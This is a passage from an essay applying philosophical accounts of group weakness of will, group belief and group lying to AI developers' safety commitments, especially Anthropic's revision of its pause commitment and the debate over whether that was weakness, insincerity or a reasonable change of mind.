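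Hernandez Flowerman uses the term "true akrasia" for cases in which a group judges a policy best but does not form an intention to carry it out. Her example is a climate bill with majority support that a minority can block in the Senate. Finally, a group may form an intention and drop it too easily, which is the kind of weakness Holton describes. For example, the United States joined the Paris climate agreement under President Obama, gave notice of withdrawal under President Trump, and rejoined after the next election. She rejects the suggestion that each administration is a separate agent, because an agent can change much of its makeup and remain the same agent.

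The example of the blocked bill is questionable because it treats majority support as the country's judgment. The constitution lets a minority prevent many decisions, so one could equally say that the country has not made up its mind. Hernandez Flowerman herself calls such obstacles a feature of the system, and sometimes a useful one. The same difficulty arises if a company's safety team recommends a pause and the chief executive decides against it. The company has acted against its own judgment only if the team's recommendation was its judgment, which depends on who had the authority to decide.

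Under her test, a revision is unreasonable if it stops the group from doing what, by its own judgment, would best serve its basic aims. This works well enough if the aims are clear. But a developer may have been founded both to make AI safe and to build the most capable models. Someone would have to rank those aims before the test could settle whether the developer may weaken a safety rule to stay competitive.

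Social scientists often explain the same failures without weakness of will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country is better off polluting whatever the others do, so all pollute and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hernandez Flowerman replies that such models oversimplify what countries want and leave out the political process by which they decide. That may be true in general, but the simpler explanation could still be right in a particular case. A developer that keeps training because it believes pausing alone would achieve nothing is acting on its judgment, so it is not akratic, although it may still have given up an earlier resolution too readily.

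### Whether good design can prevent weakness

Peter French, who argued as early as 1979 that companies can be morally responsible, thought that they should be less prone to weakness than people. On his view, a company acts when its employees act within the roles that its internal decision structure defines. This structure includes its procedures and its rules about who may decide what. Silver quotes him as writing that such structures can be "specifically built to override human weakness of will". A company can change its procedures more easily than a person can redesign their own mind. For example, it could require someone outside the product team to sign off before it releases a model.

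Silver thinks companies have barely begun to build themselves this way. An organization can have many rules and still break them, as people break their principles. Controls on employees' weakness of will would not be enough either, since an employee who efficiently follows an outdated routine is not being weak-willed.

French was describing what design could achieve, and Silver is describing companies as they are, so both could be right. If so, a company that foresees a temptation and builds no protection against it has less excuse for giving in.

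However, Silver warns that constant monitoring is expensive, can amount to domination, and may leave employees less able to handle moral problems that the rules did not anticipate. He would rather companies turn each resolution into a detailed strategy, explain it to staff, and check that their other policies do not conflict with it.

### Whether the dilemma shows a group mind

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks whether Pettit's argument assumes what it is meant to prove. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether to show Olympic diving in place of either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men*. A majority wants the diving, a majority wants to keep *Game of Thrones*, and a majority wants to keep *Mad Men*. These answers have the same structure as the votes in court, but nobody would accuse "the viewers" of being irrational, because each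 majority is made up of different people. If we accuse a court or a board of irrationality, we seem to be treating it as a single agent already.

Pettit can reply that the judges share a purpose and the viewers do not. Townsend accepts that a shared purpose gives each judge a reason to avoid inconsistent rulings, without presupposing a group agent. But he doubts that Pettit can explain how a collection of people goes on to reason as one unless it is already an agent. He tentatively suggests that a group becomes an agent partly because other people treat it as one. This suggestion fits an AI developer better than a newly formed committee, because customers, employees and regulators already hold the developer to its word.

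Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, makes a different point, about why members go along with the group. Three colleagues will take the train from the airport in Chicago only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each rejects a different one of these claims, so the group accepts all three by majority and takes the train, although no member thinks it should. If they board because each intends to follow the group's decision, their own intentions explain what happened, and a group mind adds nothing to the explanation. If they have no such intention, they are boarding against their own judgment, and Pettit needs to explain why that would be rational for them.

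One could still argue that social scientists need group minds to explain how organizations behave, whether or not the members are rational. Roth thinks this version of the argument is only as good as the social theory behind it, and there are rival theories that mention only individuals.

These objections count more against the idea of a group mind than against the practical point about companies. Even if we describe the directors' failure to pause entirely in terms of individuals, the company still announced one thing and did another, though each director acted on a consistent and honest opinion and nobody involved was weak-willed. Preventing a repeat would still require changing how the company makes and carries out decisions.

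### Rogue employees and compulsion

If managers make a decision and employees do as they please, the company may not have acted at all. Silver considers this one of the hardest problems for his view and admits he has no general solution. He compares it to distinguishing weakness from compulsion in individuals. Someone who bites their nails after resolving not to may be weak-willed, but if the urge is strong enough, we blame them less or not at all.

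The usual test is how resistible the behavior was. Silver points out that a nail-biter could always be strapped down, as Ulysses was, but that we would not normally blame them for not going that far. For a company, the test therefore depends on how much control it could and should have had over its employees. He doubts that one standard applies to all companies. But they have a reason to accept a fairly demanding one, because a company that disowns its employees' bad conduct cannot easily take credit for their good conduct.

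He treats accidents similarly. One lapse may be excusable, but a company should have done more to prevent an "accident" that happens repeatedly or when a great deal is at stake. Seven years without progress at Chairs 4 All suggests a systematic problem.

An AI developer is more likely to blame its competitors than its staff. It may argue that the race left it no choice, and if that were literally true, it would not have been akratic or weak in any other sense. Usually, however, a developer can stop but would rather avoid the losses. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new models suggests that at least a short delay is possible. A long pause could lead to much larger losses, and the test of resistibility does not specify how large a loss a company must be willing to accept before we excuse it for carrying on.

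### How it might happen at an AI developer

None of these philosophers studied an AI company, so this example applies their ideas to an imaginary one. Its board has sincerely resolved not to release any model above a danger threshold until certain safeguards are ready.

Silver's kind of weakness would show most obviously in the launch schedule. The developer has always fixed its release dates months in advance, booked computing capacity and publicity around them, and given the safety evaluators whatever time was left. Nobody changes this procedure after the board's resolution. When the evaluators find a gap in the safeguards ten days before a release, everyone treats the date as settled. The staff are following company procedure in good faith, and some have never read the resolution.

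Incentives could have the same result even if everyone has read it. Suppose product managers earn bonuses for successful launches but nothing for rightly postponing one. The company has then judged that it should wait but has given the people involved little reason to do so. Silver makes a similar point about firms in general, noting that employees may respond directly to pressure for revenue after the firm has centrally decided to give up some revenue.

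Other weaknesses would arise near the top. If a few executives decide on a pause, the people who have to carry it out may sincerely think it a mistake and find reasons to delay, as in Pettit's account. Information can also change on its way up. An evaluator might write that a safeguard failed in several tests, a manager might summarize this as "some remaining issues", and the board might then approve a release it would have refused had it seen the original. Or the staff may stop proposing a pause because they assume the board would never agree to one, much as climate negotiators might stop asking for 1.5°C. The board then chooses between two launch dates without ever considering a pause.

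Finally, the board might reopen the resolution. It might meet a week after a rival's release, hear that the missing safeguards will take another six months, and conclude that the original threshold was too cautious. The board may be right, but it is reconsidering just when the resolution was supposed to hold.

A better release calendar would help with the first of these problems but not the last. The two would also look different to an outside investigator. If the calendar were at fault, the investigator could compare a rule the company still endorses with what its staff did. If the board had reopened its resolution, the investigator would find a new rule, published with reasons, and conduct that complied with it.

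## The view that the stated values were never the company's own

Publishing a new rule with reasons does not show that a company ever had a real resolution to reconsider. Some critics think companies cannot have resolutions because they do not have minds. Others accept that companies have aims but think an AI developer's real aim is growth or profit, whatever it publishes about safety. These are separate arguments, and it is difficult to hold both.

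### Only people decide

Silver cites Manuel Velasquez and John Hasnas as critics who think that blame for a company's conduct belongs to people inside it. On this view, a company wants, intends or judges something only in a metaphorical sense. A board resolution records what several people agreed to. If the company later does something else, some people chose that too, and calling the company weak-willed hides who they were.

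An individualist would explain what Anthropic meant by its pause commitment entirely in terms of what each of its directors and executives believed when the company made the commitment and when it removed it. One may have sincerely intended to keep it, another may have thought it would never apply, and a third may have joined after the company made it.

One way to support this view is to deny that companies can have beliefs. Overgaard and Salice argue in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to bring its content to mind in a conscious judgment. If groups are not conscious, they cannot literally believe anything. This is awkward for defenders of corporate responsibility, most of whom deny that companies are conscious. Silver also mentions critics who think companies lack the necessary control over themselves, or that employees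 cannot set aside their own reasons and act on the company's.

Many defenders reject this condition because they define such states by their role in guiding behavior. If a developer concludes that a model is dangerous and therefore tightens security and briefs the board, these defenders will call that conclusion a belief. The two sides disagree about what belief is, and facts about Anthropic are unlikely to settle that.

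Defenders can also point out that a company's promises outlast the people who made them. If every director who approved a pause commitment in 2023 had left by 2026, the company would still have made the promise, and the new directors could not dismiss it as somebody else's. This shows that companies can have obligations, but not that they have a will. A company's debts also outlast its directors, and nobody thinks that owing money requires a mind.

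The individualist argument rules out corporate insincerity as well as corporate weakness of will. Hyska (2023), discussing the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, notes that an agent must be able to believe and assert things before it can lie, and on the individualist view companies have no beliefs. An individualist who accuses a developer of lying must therefore mean that particular people lied, and will need evidence about those people. Some of them may instead have been weak-willed in the ordinary way.

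### Profit as the operative aim

A critic who grants that companies have minds can still doubt that safety was ever one of a developer's aims. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made an economic argument that supports this doubt. Gallagher thinks Anthropic has since proved them right (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

The argument is that a safety-minded developer must work at the frontier to influence how AI develops, because there it can study the most capable models and attract the best researchers. Frontier training is so expensive that only large technology companies and, to a much lesser extent, big investors can pay for it. These backers have to justify the expense, so they will hesitate to spend billions on a model that the developer might withhold for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous rival or build a model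 themselves. A developer that wants their money must therefore act as a profit maximizer. If it refuses, it falls behind and a profit-maximizing company takes its place.

Hermle and Leicht expect the same result even from honest, well-meaning leaders, who can tell themselves that revenue pays for safety research. They cite the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days, Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, came close to hiring most of OpenAI's staff, and Altman returned.

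Hermle and Leicht accept that profit and safety often coincide, since customers want reliable products. The two conflict when a safety rule would cost the company a great deal. A scaling policy is valid only as long as the company's leaders want it to be, and nobody outside can enforce it. They therefore predicted that such policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They also explained that a profit maximizer might publish one anyway because it can ease the pressure for regulation and encourage lawmakers to start from the industry's own ideas.

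The weakest step in this argument is the inference that a developer that needs capital must maximize profit. Backers want large returns, but they won't necessarily abandon a developer that gives up some revenue. Microsoft invested in OpenAI while OpenAI capped its investors' returns. Breaking a public promise may also drive away employees and lose customers' trust. It seems safer to conclude that a frontier developer must make a lot of money but still has some room to act on other values.

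Gallagher's main evidence comes from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

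These remarks fit Hermle and Leicht's account of the pressure, but they do not show that Anthropic was insincere. If the company had never cared about its rule, it could have admitted that a model was dangerous and carried on. The pressure to find the models safe suggests that the rule influenced Anthropic's behavior, though perhaps only because the company did not want to be seen breaking it.

The prediction was fairly good. In 2026 Anthropic removed the promise that could have hurt it most, but it kept its existing safeguards, so "discarded" is too strong for the policy as a whole. A weak-willed company would probably have removed the promise too, and a company with good reasons to change its mind might have done the same, so the prediction's success doesn't establish Anthropic's motive.

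A critic who infers a company's motives from its conduct needs an account of what makes an aim the company's own. The best candidate is the one that defenders of corporate minds use against Velasquez and Hasnas. If a company's aims are the states that guide its conduct, then a value that never guides its conduct is not one of its aims, however often the company states it. This standard is hard for the critic to meet, because a value that guides a company most of the time and gives way under heavy pressure is still one of its values. A company that gives way like this may just be weak-willed.

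### Lies, bullshit and promises a company cannot keep

If the stated values were not the company's own, it still matters how it came to state them. Lackey argues that groups can lie and can also "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring whether what one says is true. *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio 2022) quotes her definition, on which a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive its audience about it.

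*Group belief reconceived* (De Ridder, 2022) reproduces her two main examples, one of a lie and one of bullshit. In the first, which is slightly fictionalized, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and dangerous. For financial reasons, they agree that the company's official position will be the opposite, and they advertise it. In the second, BP's managers announce after the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that the chemicals they are using to disperse the oil are safe. They have no idea whether this is true and choose the statement to protect the company's money and reputation.

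Both examples concern statements of fact, whereas a pause commitment is a promise. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) extends the discussion to promises with the case of a university faculty whose donor, E-Corp, is caught up in a scandal. The faculty needs money and privately decides to accept E-Corp's if any is offered. But E-Corp is in financial trouble, and everyone is sure that no offer will come, so the faculty pledges to its students that it will never accept E-Corp's money. The faculty believes that it never will, but Marsili still counts the pledge as a lie because a promise also expresses an intention, which the faculty lacks.

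When Anthropic first promised to pause, the models that would need its highest safety levels were several generations away. If its leaders had privately agreed to keep training whatever happened, the promise would have been a lie, even if they were confident that a pause would never be needed. If they had never considered what they would do and chose the wording because it sounded responsible, it would have been closer to bullshit. There is no public evidence that either happened.

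The leaders may also have meant the promise and expected to keep it, but led a company that could not. Hermle and Leicht's argument supports this possibility better than it supports lying, because the pressures they describe would defeat honest leaders too. If investors would have made a pause impossible, rather than just very expensive, the argument also rules out weakness of will. It would show insincerity only if the leaders believed a pause was impossible when they promised one. A chief executive who wants to pause but privately expects investors to prevent it misleads people by promising that the company will pause.

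### What a company believes

Whether a company has lied depends on what it believed, and philosophers disagree about how to determine that. In *Group belief*, on Oxford University Press's blog, Lackey argues against the popular view that a group believes whatever its members openly agree to accept as the group's position. She objects that this view would make Philip Morris sincere, because its directors agreed on the official position and the company would therefore believe its own advertisements.

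*Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) describes a similar objection by Lackey to Pettit's approach. Her example has the same structure as the earlier vote on pausing. Three directors of a tobacco company all believe smoking is dangerous, but one thinks it causes only lung cancer, another only emphysema, and the third only heart disease. Since a majority rejects each danger, Pettit's approach implies that the company believes smoking is safe and can say so honestly. Lackey thinks the company would be lying.

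*Believing is said of groups in many ways* questions this with a different example, a public health committee of three members whose misleading evidence suggests that smoking is harmless. Each member needs to be more than 95 percent confident before believing something so important. The committee considers three diseases. Each member is 99 percent sure that smoking does not cause two of them and 93 percent sure that it does not cause the third, which is different for each member. No member can be more than 93 percent confident that smoking causes none of the three, so no member believes that it is safe. But the committee's average confidence is (99 + 99 + 93) / 3 = 97 percent for each disease. If the committee is also more than 95 percent confident about all three together, it could honestly say that smoking is safe.

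But if it treats the risks as independent, its confidence falls to 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91 percent, which is too low. A count of yes and no votes would not show this. The same could happen at an AI developer whose board clears a model of each danger separately and never asks how confident it is that the model is safe overall.

Lackey's own proposal ties a group's beliefs more closely to its members'. A significant percentage of the members with authority over the matter must hold the belief, and their reasons must not seriously contradict one another. Silver cites three replies to her work:

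- **De Ridder** keeps the idea of joint agreement but adds that the members must think their procedure is likely to reach the truth. The directors of Philip Morris know that theirs is not, so the company does not believe its advertisements. This also covers a board that defers to a friendly outside expert. If the directors think the expert is wrong on this occasion, the company does not acquire the expert's opinion by adopting it.
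- **Marsili** drops the requirement that a liar intend to deceive, and counts a group as lying if it thinks its statement is more likely false than true. He also distinguishes lying from misleading. A company that knows its e-cigarettes can explode might advertise, truthfully, that the *smoke* is safe. In the same way, a developer could mislead readers with a prominent safety promise and an obscure exception, without saying anything false.
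- **Hormio** proposes that an honest group statement must not conflict with what the group has said or knows, unless the group gives a coherent reason for the change. The group must also have formed its position in good faith, from the best evidence available. She distinguishes lies from honest mistakes and from "narrative confusion", in which a new group makes inconsistent statements because its members have not yet settled what it stands for.

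De Ridder's condition explains why Philip Morris does not believe what it says, but not why it believes the opposite, which Lackey's definition of lying requires. Hormio's proposal is more useful when a company rewrites a rule. Anthropic gave a coherent reason for its change of position in 2026, which it described as a response to a collective action problem. It is harder to tell from a published policy whether Anthropic reached the new position in good faith.

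Silver thinks that Lackey's objections do not affect theories on which a company's attitudes depend on how it functions. In *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, Schwengerer (2022) makes the bolder argument that Philip Morris really does believe smoking is safe, and that we should blame it for ignoring evidence instead of for lying. This seems much too generous, because a board could then make almost any statement sincere by voting to accept it.

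### Silver's two tests

Silver acknowledges that weakness is hard to distinguish from insincerity. If Chairs 4 All has done nothing to carry out its mission statement on diversity, people will doubt that the statement was sincere. He suggests asking whether the company has a history of doing what it says, and whether the lapse departs from the strategy shown in its conduct. A convenient lapse that clearly departs from that strategy looks more like weakness.

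A company's record of keeping its promises means little if they have been easy to keep. Marsili's faculty would never have accepted E-Corp's money if E-Corp had never offered any. Likewise, a developer whose safeguards have always been ready in time has kept its promise to pause without ever having to pause.

A kept promise is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sincere company keeps 95 percent of promises that require little sacrifice and an insincere one keeps 90 percent. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a company keep ten of these promises should put the odds that it is sincere at only about 1.7 to 1. Now suppose a sincere company would keep a promise that requires a large sacrifice 60 percent of the time, and an insincere one 10 percent. Seeing a company keep just one such promise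 should raise the odds from even to 6 to 1.

The other test has a similar problem. Until a promise becomes expensive to keep, a sincere developer and an insincere one may follow the same strategy of raising money, releasing models and doing some safety research. If the developer then drops its promise and carries on, it is not clearly departing from its past behavior. Under the test, this continuity would be a sign of insincerity, but a sincere company that had never faced the choice before could have the same record.

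The test also fits poorly with Silver's own example. Silver presents Chairs 4 All as a typical case of weakness, but the company looks insincere by this test because it went seven years without making any progress on diversity, so its failure was entirely in line with its demonstrated strategy. The longer a company's weakness lasts, the more it looks like a deliberate strategy under this test.

The test works better if "strategy" includes preparation. A developer that expects to keep a pause commitment has reason to warn its investors, hold enough cash to survive a delay and avoid contracts that depend on a fixed release date. It can do all this before the promise costs it any sales. Gallagher describes contrary evidence. Shortly before a California law began requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply, leaving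 its more detailed policy legally unenforceable. This suggests that Anthropic did not want a court to hold it to the stronger promises, although a company can sincerely intend to keep a promise without wanting to be sued over it.

### Whether anything could count against the view

The view's main weakness is that its defenders can explain almost anything. They can call a kept promise marketing and a broken one proof. Hermle and Leicht come close to this when they suggest that the remaining safety-minded structures have survived only because they have not yet interfered with profit. If so, a structure's survival can never count as evidence that the developer holds its stated values. Defenders could just as easily dismiss Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay new models by calling it an investment in the company's reputation.

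A broken promise is weaker evidence of insincerity than these critics assume. On the invented figures above, a sincere company would break a very costly promise 40 percent of the time and an insincere one 90 percent of the time. If the odds that a company is sincere start out even, seeing it break such a promise should lower them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent, which is good reason for suspicion but far from proof.

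The critics could make their view testable by saying in advance what a profit maximizer would not do. For example, they might predict that no developer will hold back a finished and profitable model for a year while its rivals sell theirs, unless a law or a large customer requires it. If a developer did so without such a requirement, that would be strong evidence against their view. They could also claim only that developers usually choose profit when it conflicts with safety. That would be easier to defend, but it would allow that safety is among a developer's values and is sometimes outweighed.

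## The view that dropping the commitment was a reasonable change of mind

Anthropic's defenders can accept that the pause commitment was sincere and that keeping it would have been expensive. They claim that keeping it would also have been a mistake, so the company was right to drop it. The fullest defense comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He had argued for the change for about a year and was enthusiastic about it when it came in February 2026.

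### What scaling policies were for

Karnofsky says scaling policies had three goals: to make developers build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about which AI capabilities were dangerous. He never counted on one company pausing for long without a law requiring it. He thought a few developers might slow down somewhat if they were far ahead, but the policies could succeed without that. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else to stop them, as long as it told its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

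On this view, a policy can be useful even if the company would drop it in some circumstances. Karnofsky's main example is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks. Engineers had to build classifiers into the systems that serve customers, other staff had to deal with customers whom the classifiers wrongly blocked, and partners selling the models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks the work would not have succeeded without something like the policy, mainly because everyone knew leadership had publicly adopted the goal. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to give the new Roadmap similar force, though he admits he cannot be sure.

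The example supports him only in part. Anthropic says it had hoped the original policy would make staff treat important safeguards as requirements for launching and training models. The jailbreak work therefore succeeded under a rule that could delay releases, and public goals that can't delay them may not work as well. The Roadmap goal that Anthropic reached early in October 2026 is some evidence that they can.

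### Promises that bind a company to the wrong act

Karnofsky also objects more generally to fixed promises in a fast-changing field. A rigid promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it forecasts well, but harder to do the right thing if it forecasts badly. Staff may then follow the letter of a requirement they consider pointless, and safety researchers may spend their time on compliance instead of more important work. People elsewhere in the company may also come to resent safety measures in general.

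Karnofsky saw some of this in Anthropic's work on ASL-3 security. The company put much of its effort into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He considers that a reasonable bet, but worries that it distracted from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

The higher safety levels posed a larger problem. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thought the prospect of such a pause was distorting the company's assessments of risk.

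He would rather seek the largest reduction in risk for a given cost to the business. This makes sense if, as he believes, modest safety improvements make a real difference to the outcome. Someone who thinks that only drastically stronger measures can prevent a catastrophe will see little value in modest improvements and be more willing to accept a rule that sometimes stops a company unnecessarily.

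### A lone pause in the grey zone

Anthropic's official argument is that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that some firms close to the frontier would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning, and that the companies are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma.

A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a developer may be in what he calls a grey zone, where it can no longer make a good case that its models are safe but cannot show that they are dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models would help people make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic explains that its models pass most of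 the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that this is not enough to show danger. Laboratory studies are more informative, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

In these conditions, Karnofsky expects a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a proposal to end a race is more credible from someone who is winning it. He does not rule out a lone pause, and has privately written down circumstances that might call for one. But those circumstances depend on politics and on which evidence people would find convincing, and he has little confidence that anyone could turn them into a sound rule in advance.

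GovAI is more hopeful about the effect of a pause. It argues that stopping would credibly signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could prompt action on the collective problem that Anthropic describes. A Risk Report that called the risk unacceptably high but justified a release anyway would not get the same reaction. Neither side has much evidence, since no leading developer has stopped for long. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is a poor test of the effects of a years-long pause.

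The assumption that Anthropic would remain the careful developer is also questionable. If it has to keep up with a reckless rival, it will have less time for the precautions that were supposed to make its presence at the frontier valuable. Mowshowitz points out that the 2024 escape clause was based on the assumption that Anthropic would add little to the existing risk. The new policy allows Anthropic to reach a dangerous threshold first if a rival is close behind, and it might then add considerably to the risk.

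Other critics think Anthropic helped create the political climate that it now cites as a reason for dropping the commitment. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz says Amodei had repeatedly disparaged the idea of a pause and should have told the public that one was possible and desirable. GovAI makes the point more mildly, arguing that if only regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement. By the end of 2026 Amodei was calling for a legal limit on the pace of development. This partly answers the complaint, but it came only after Anthropic had dropped its own rule.

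### GovAI's three options

GovAI compares three options that Anthropic had. The first was to keep the promise and pause when its safeguards fell short, which Anthropic believed would make it fall behind. The second was to keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, but this would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third was to drop the promise, explain why, and introduce other measures. GovAI prefers the third because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining a commitment that the company will not follow.

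GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favorably, largely because of the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. It still worries that Anthropic will mostly be evaluating itself, and that other developers will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

Karnofsky considered writing the new policy but holding it back until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He thought staff would then have had two incompatible plans to work from. He also feared that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Some developers may have drawn that lesson anyway.

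GovAI's preference depends on its prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, so in its view the company gave up little by dropping the promise. Anthropic also had options beyond these three, and the case against an open-ended pause does not apply to all of them. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could also have promised a pause of limited length, such as three months, which would have been much less likely to make it lose its position.

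### When it is reasonable to reconsider

Even if the new policy is better, Anthropic may have been too ready to reconsider the old one. Temptation is hard to guard against because, as Schwenkler observes, it exploits the often perfectly rational process of revising our decisions. Someone who has decided to spend the morning writing a paper should drop the plan for a family emergency, but not to watch soccer on television. In both cases, something now seems more important to them than the paper.

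Holton separates these cases by asking what the resolution was for. He adds in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that a person who becomes convinced that a resolution rested on a false premise is not weak-willed in giving it up, even if the new conviction is unreasonable. The exception is a conviction that is merely a rationalization brought on by the temptation. Critics of Anthropic therefore cannot prove weakness of will just by showing that Karnofsky is wrong about the effects of a pause.

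Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* describes some habits that Holton thinks are reasonable. These include reconsidering a resolution when the reasons for it no longer hold, and not reconsidering it when faced with a temptation one foresaw when making it. New and relevant information is a good reason to reconsider, but a temptation one foresaw doesn't count as new information.

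According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it can be rational to leave a resolution alone even if you would decide to revise it on reflection, but it is irrational to reconsider it, conclude that you should revise it, and then not do so. A person can sometimes refuse to think about the matter, but this is much harder for a company that calls its policy a living document and employs people to improve it. After a year of internal debate, Anthropic had concluded that its rule was doing harm, and on this view it would have been irrational to keep it. If the company was at fault, it was for reopening the question or for letting the wrong considerations settle it.

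### Whether competition was new information

The developers of these policies had foreseen competition. METR's original proposal discussed what would happen if careful developers slowed down and others rushed ahead. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky warned that responsible developers could be at a disadvantage in a "high-stakes, global technology race" if others ignored the rules. He suggested an escape clause for that situation, which he hoped was not imminent. Anthropic put a broader escape clause in its policy the same year.

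Anthropic also says it recognized from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone. It hoped that by the time those safeguards were required, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help.

That help did not come, but Karnofsky says the poor outlook for regulation was already well known by February 2026 and did not prompt the revision. At most, it was new since 2023. In his Carnegie primer, he still imagined that policymakers might be able to write regulations based on tested commitments in about two years. A company can learn something gradually and act on it late without being unreasonable. But if Anthropic had known for some time that regulation was unlikely, it cannot present the lack of regulation as a surprise that forced the revision.

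Karnofsky mainly argues instead that Anthropic had learned about flaws in the policy's design, which is the better defense by Holton's standards. In 2023 nobody had tried to run a company under such a policy. Anthropic learned only by trying that its tests could leave it in the grey zone for months, and that distant requirements did little to guide its daily work. However, Anthropic says in version 3.0 that a collective action problem drove the change. This was the reason it had most clearly anticipated, so its official explanation is weaker than Karnofsky's.

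He could reply that the pause commitment was never meant to withstand this kind of competition. Perhaps Anthropic resolved not to cut corners for revenue, but did not resolve to stop even if stopping would make the world less safe. Dropping the rule for safety reasons would then be no more weak-willed than leaving one's desk for a family emergency. The 2024 escape clause supports this reading, but the original 2023 policy does not, because it made an exception only for an extreme emergency, and Anthropic already had ordinary competitors at the time. The commercial and safety motives are also hard to separate in practice, because a close rival gives a company both a commercial reason to continue and an argument that continuing is safer.

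Ginet discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which you only have to intend on Monday to drink a toxin on Wednesday to receive a huge reward on Tuesday. By Wednesday you already have the reward and no reason to drink. Ginet contrasts this with an ordinary resolution to resist a temptation, which a person makes believing that a later change of mind would be an error. The person in the puzzle expects that a later change of mind would be correct, which makes it hard to form the intention rationally.

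If Anthropic in 2023 would have regarded a future decision to drop the rule under competitive pressure as an error, then it had made a real resolution, and competition was part of what that resolution had to withstand. If it would have regarded the decision as sensible, then it had not firmly resolved to pause, and its public promise was stronger than its intention. Karnofsky's view is close to the second case. He always expected the first version to change a great deal, and says he would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had known that people would think it dishonorable to loosen it. His account helps to clear Anthropic of weakness of will, but it makes the original promise harder to defend.

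### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had believed the promise, and some Anthropic employees had encouraged them to. Mowshowitz quotes an online exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the passage committing Anthropic to pause, and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses.

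Habryka had been asking Anthropic employees about an earlier understanding that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees denied that the company had ever promised this, and said he could hold it to the scaling policy instead. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, likewise says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and later pointed to the scaling policy instead. He says the company then removed the central promise of that policy too.

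The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that its commitments were firm. He says the company and its staff used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but its authors had wanted to make regulation more likely. He conceded that many employees, himself included, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this "reflected pretty poor judgement".

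Karnofsky answers that the policy's text always allowed for revision, and said that Anthropic might revise it if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company is responsible for that impression. He has said that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, or of major decisions people based on those promises. His own Carnegie primer may have added to the impression, since he wrote there that Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause as needed. In the same primer, he warned readers not to expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

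Hubinger has defended his comments by saying that he was describing the limits the policy set, not promising that they would never change. Habryka thinks this misses the point, because a company that can change its rule whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic could change the policy so easily, since this revision took a year of hard work.

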